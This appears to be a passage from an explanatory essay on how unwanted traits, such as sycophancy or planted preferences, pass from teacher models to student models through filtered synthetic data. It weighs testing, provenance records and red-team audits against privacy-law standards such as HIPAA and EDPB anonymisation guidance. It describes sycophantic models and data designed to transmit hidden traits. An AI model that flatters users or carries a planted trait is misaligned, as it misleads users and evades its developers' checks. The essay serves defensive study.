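A sensible first step is to choose a teacher with a known history. Researchers were able to trace OLMo 3's sycophancy to its preference data because the developers had published the data and the model's earlier versions. A known history also helps show whether two sources are independent. For example, two suppliers that used the same commercial model to write their data should count as one source. But even published histories can be wrong, as they were for the Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights.

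The developer can then test the teacher before it generates any data, using the same instructions it will have while generating. In the OLMo 3 research, the teachers' sycophancy rates predicted the students' sycophancy far better than reading the data did. If a teacher shows no sycophancy in 1,000 independent test conversations, its true rate is probably below 0.3% (with 95% confidence). This bound applies only to conversations like those in the test.

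Recording provenance means noting which model wrote each example, what base model and instructions it had, and what the filter removed. These records don't stop a trait from passing to the student, but if someone later finds a fault in a teacher, the developer can find the affected data and retrain any student trained on it. Multi-Source Consensus Distillation can't work without such records, and Narang and colleagues warn that one supplier posing as several could create the agreement it relies on.

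Finally, the developer can test the student with the system prompts and numerical precision it will have in use. Ideally, the developer would also test a control student trained on another teacher's answers to the same tasks, because otherwise it is hard to separate the teacher's influence from the effects of the tasks. Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. The student with 2.5% bad medical answers gave 2 such answers out of 80, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 9%. Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's is a useful precaution, but it doesn't replace the test.

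| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | Each response's risk is at most *R* times the average risk of the safest *s* models | At least *s* models are safe on that prompt | Often gives no response, and leakage adds up over a dataset |
| Multi-Source Consensus Distillation | Nothing proved, but it greatly reduced harms in tests | The benefit has more sources than any single harm | One teacher per source and a rewrite of all the responses |
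| PATE | A limit on the influence of one record or one teacher | Each record reaches only one teacher | Hundreds of teachers, and a privacy loss for each label |
| Private text generation from a batch of prompts | A limit on the influence of one source prompt | Each prompt's batch doesn't depend on the other prompts | Weaker protection with each private token |
| Partition certificates | An output survives changes to *k* training examples | Each example is in only one shard | Up to hundreds of models for every answer |
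| Teacher with a known history | Nothing proved | The published history is accurate | Fewer teachers to choose from |
| Testing the teacher | An estimate of how often it shows the tested traits | The test resembles the prompts used to generate data | Test prompts for each trait |
| Recording provenance | Nothing proved, but it makes faults easier to trace | Suppliers report their sources honestly | Record-keeping for every example |
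| Testing the student | An estimate of how often it shows the tested traits | The test resembles real use | A control student, and new tests for each version |

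## Where does the comparison with anonymization fail?

Most of what a developer can do about traits today produces evidence but not proof. A hospital that publishes patient records has good reason to distrust such evidence, because it can't take the records back if someone later finds a better attack. Some differences between the developer's position and the hospital's make weak evidence easier to accept, while others make filtering harder than anonymization.

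### Keeping the data and testing the student

Once a data holder has published a file, anyone can copy it and try to re-identify people in it later. The likelihood of re-identification typically rises over time as techniques improve and more outside information becomes available, according to the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators.

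A developer can keep the training data private, train a student, test it, and delete both if the student turns out badly. Time also matters less because the student's weights stay the same once training ends. A training method invented later can't transfer more of the trait to an existing student, so the developer needs new tests only for new students or new uses.

The option to start again is the best reason to think that developers can manage with less than a certificate, but it helps less when starting again means discarding more work. A developer can throw away a fine-tuned student with little loss, but will be much more reluctant to start again after mixing model-written text into months of pretraining. A developer who publishes the dataset or the student's weights loses the option altogether because, like the hospital, they can't take back what they released.

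### A leak without an attacker

Someone has to make an effort to re-identify a record, and privacy law relies on this. According to the EDPB's summary of the case law, EU courts can disregard a way of identifying people if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. A student model can acquire a trait during training without anyone intending it, so a prohibition can't deter it.

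Suppose 1,000 people download a file of anonymized records, one in a hundred tries to identify somebody, and half of those who try succeed, which makes five breaches. If 1,000 developers each train a student model on a dataset that passes on a trait half the time, 500 of the models acquire it.

The holder of an uninteresting dataset can expect most recipients not to try to identify anyone in it, but a developer can't expect a student model to ignore its training data. Even so, the EDPB warns data holders against counting on a recipient's lack of motivation, partly because people can identify someone by accident.

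The lack of an attacker also helps the developer, because in ordinary training nobody is looking for the best way to bring out the trait, as an attacker would with a secret. Hu and colleagues, for example, had to alter the training before their Llama students picked up the preference. A developer who trains in the usual way may therefore avoid traits that such a search would bring out, unless someone designed the data to pass them on.

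### When a signal becomes behaviour

Twenty-nine yes-or-no facts are enough to single out one of about 340 million Americans if each fact halves the number of people who fit, because $2^{29}$ is about 537 million. The harm occurs as soon as someone uses those facts to put a name to a medical record.

Developers have an advantage over people who anonymize data, because traits come in degrees and a signal in the data matters only if training turns it into behaviour. In several of Kim and Choi's experiments, the student's preferences shifted but its answers stayed the same. An amount of information that would do serious harm in a hospital file may have no effect in a training set.

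A developer can mistake an untested behaviour for an absent one. A trait may appear only under a certain system prompt, as one student model's preference for wolves did. Tests can also easily miss rare behaviours. If a trait causes one extra harmful answer in every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. A service with 10 million conversations a day would produce 1,000 of those answers daily.

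### A trait is a general fact

Differential privacy hides individuals while letting people learn about the population. The EDPB's draft makes much the same distinction. From the statement "Green is a popular colour", someone might infer that a man called Connor likes green. The inference may well be right, but the statement is still anonymous because the inference relies on knowledge about people in general.

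For harder cases, the EDPB suggests producing the release twice, once with all the data and once without a given person's records. If an inference about that person works equally well from both versions, it doesn't depend on their records and doesn't count against the release.

A teacher model's fondness for green, like the colour's popularity in a population, can affect the whole dataset, so removing any one example would make almost no difference. A dataset full of the teacher's trait would therefore pass a test that measures what one record contributes.

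The comparison fails most seriously over which facts need hiding, and this difference makes the developer's problem harder. Privacy statisticians have been able to help both researchers and patients, because researchers mostly want general facts, such as how common diabetes is at each age, and patients want to hide facts about themselves. A developer wants the student to learn some general facts about the teacher, such as how it solves equations, but not others, such as how easily it gives in to users. Nobody has found a similarly clear line between skills and traits.

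### Who has been harmed?

Failures of anonymization have affected people who can be named. Reporters found Thelma Arnold through searches she never meant to publish. The evidence on whether traits pass through filtered text comes mostly from models that researchers built for their experiments, and those experiments include no case of a user harmed by such a trait. This weakens the case for burdensome precautions, especially any that would greatly reduce the student model's skill.

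But the lack of known victims is less reassuring than it may seem. Arnold could recognize her own searches, whereas someone whose chatbot agrees with a mistaken belief can't tell whether the habit came from a teacher model, human ratings or something else. Most companies don't publish the information that researchers needed to trace the sycophancy in OLMo 3. The attacks on the Massachusetts and Netflix records were also researchers' demonstrations, and they were good evidence of what other people could do.

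### A list of fields or an expert's opinion

Privacy law has had to set standards for anonymous data without waiting for proofs. Under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital can exempt patient records from the law's privacy rule in two ways. The Department of Health and Human Services says in its guidance that both leave a very small risk of identification.

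The simpler way, called Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 kinds of detail, including names, telephone numbers, full-face photographs and every part of a date except the year. The first three digits of a ZIP code can stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. These limits work against Sweeney's original attack. HHS cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and the first three ZIP code digits single out only about 0.04% of Americans.

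The hospital also must not have "actual knowledge" that the remaining details could identify someone. For example, it can't leave in an occupation such as "former president of the State University". But HHS says knowing about published re-identification studies doesn't by itself count as actual knowledge.

A similar rule for synthetic data could require developers to remove the teacher's name and any example that displays a trait on an official list, and to exclude teachers they know to have such a trait. The rule would be easy to follow and check. But identifying details in a hospital file are mostly in predictable places, while the dolphin-loving teacher passed on its preference through faithful paraphrases of unrelated sentences. The rule would also reward developers for not testing their teachers, because it would exclude only those with known traits.

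A better list would cover how the developer made the data. It might require that someone other than the teacher chose the tasks, that the developer tested the teacher for certain traits, and that the teacher and student have different base models. Even a developer who met every requirement could pass on a trait, because traits sometimes cross between unrelated models.

The other way to satisfy HIPAA is through an expert's determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of an "anticipated recipient" identifying anyone is very small, even with other information reasonably available to that recipient, and must document the methods and results. HHS sets no numerical limit for "very small" and requires no particular qualification of the expert.

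The risk of re-identifying people in a dataset depends on the setting. HHS notes that voter lists were free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so an expert might consider the same data riskier in North Carolina. An expert who approves two versions of a file, say one with precise ages and one with precise locations, has to make sure nobody can combine them. Some experts put a time limit on their approval because technology and outside data change.

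An expert on synthetic data could train the intended student model, compare it with a control student, and sign a dated report. This approach suits the problem because the outcome depends on the student, and it makes a particular person answerable for the judgement. However, the expert would have no established science to apply. A privacy expert can use census figures to estimate how many people share an age and a postcode, but no equivalent figures exist for traits.

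### The motivated intruder

The British data protection regulator asks data holders to consider the motivated intruder test. The intruder starts with no inside knowledge but can search the internet, libraries and public records, and can question people who may know more. The regulator doesn't assume that the intruder has specialist hacking skills or would commit burglary. If such an intruder would probably fail to identify anyone in the data, the holder has good grounds to treat it as anonymous.

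For synthetic data, a developer could give an outside team the filtered dataset, the student's base model and a fixed budget, and ask them to find the teacher's trait. The team would need to train student models on the data as well as read it.

The developer could also measure how well the team detects traits by including some datasets with planted traits. If the team found the trait in all 20 such datasets, the developer could be 95% confident that its true detection rate for traits of that kind was at least 86%. A failure to find anything in the real dataset would then be much more informative.

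The result still depends on the intruder's tools, and what an ordinarily competent intruder can do changes, as it did when chatbots made re-identification easier. The planted traits may also be easier to find than traits that arise by accident during training.

### Anonymous to one recipient

In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's highest court considered whether data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. According to the court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that failed in 2017, to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. The agency sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names.

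Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed. He argued that the comments were still personal data because the SRB had the information to link each code to a person.

The Court held that such data are not personal for everyone in all cases. They were personal for the SRB, but might not be for Deloitte. According to the full judgment, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the data would be non-personal for Deloitte only if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in other ways, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information.

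The Court didn't decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. When the SRB collected the comments, it had to tell the commenters who might receive their data, so only the SRB's own ability to identify them mattered. The SRB therefore lost on this point, even though the Court accepted that the same data could have a different status depending on who held it.

EU lawmakers have since debated whether to add such a test to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The European Commission proposed a version in November 2025. In February 2026, EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject it, saying it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data and did not match the Court's rulings. A compromise text from May dropped the proposal, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

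White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for coded data. Negotiations with the European Parliament were still waiting for the Parliament's position. Tar (2026) reports in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that one of the lawmakers leading the Parliament's work also opposes changing the definition.

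The wording of the definition therefore hasn't changed, and the Court's interpretation still applies. The EDPB's draft guidelines follow that interpretation by assessing anonymity separately for each relevant recipient. They also offer a simpler, more cautious method that ignores differences between recipients. The public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October.

### Clearing a dataset for a named student

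A developer could take the same approach and clear a dataset for one student model and one training recipe. The clearance would specify the exact base model, the training method and settings, the number of examples, and the system prompts and numerical precision the student will be deployed with. It would also list the traits tested for and report how the student compared with a control.

This is the most promising rule to borrow from privacy law, because the effect of a dataset depends on the student model, much as the risk from a file of records depends on the recipient. It also makes the developer's task manageable, since a developer can usually train and test one student but not every possible one.

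The clearance would have to be narrow. Changing the LoRA rank can strongly affect how much of a trait passes on, so approval at one rank would not show that the dataset is safe at another. A supplier clearing a dataset for five base models at four ranks, with three training runs per combination, would have to train 60 students plus controls. Each new version of a base model would need its own tests.

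Clearing a dataset for one student also doesn't make it safe for the next. For the Court, coded data count as personal when a recipient passes them to a third party and nobody can rule out that the third party has reasonable means to identify people. This applies to the transfer and to whatever the third party does with the data. The EDPB adds that if such a transfer is likely, the data can be personal for the sender too. By analogy, a clearance should lapse when the dataset goes to another developer, and a supplier could never get one for a dataset it meant to publish for anyone to use.

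Restricting who receives the data may not be enough either. Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, points out that even if a holder of genetic data doesn't share it with a person's relatives, the relatives' DNA could still be used to identify that person. Similarly, a supplier might refuse to sell a dataset to a company that uses a certain open model, but another buyer could download that model later.

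A supplier could forbid this in a contract. The EDPB says that contracts should only complement technical measures, since the parties can revise or disregard them. But Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the board has accepted anonymization backed by contracts for the click data that Google must share with rival search engines, while calling those data highly unique. In its comments (Talus, 2026), the board warns that the same measures might not be sufficient elsewhere and asks the European Commission to monitor them closely. A supplier of training data would find such monitoring difficult, because a buyer can fine-tune any model on its own computers.
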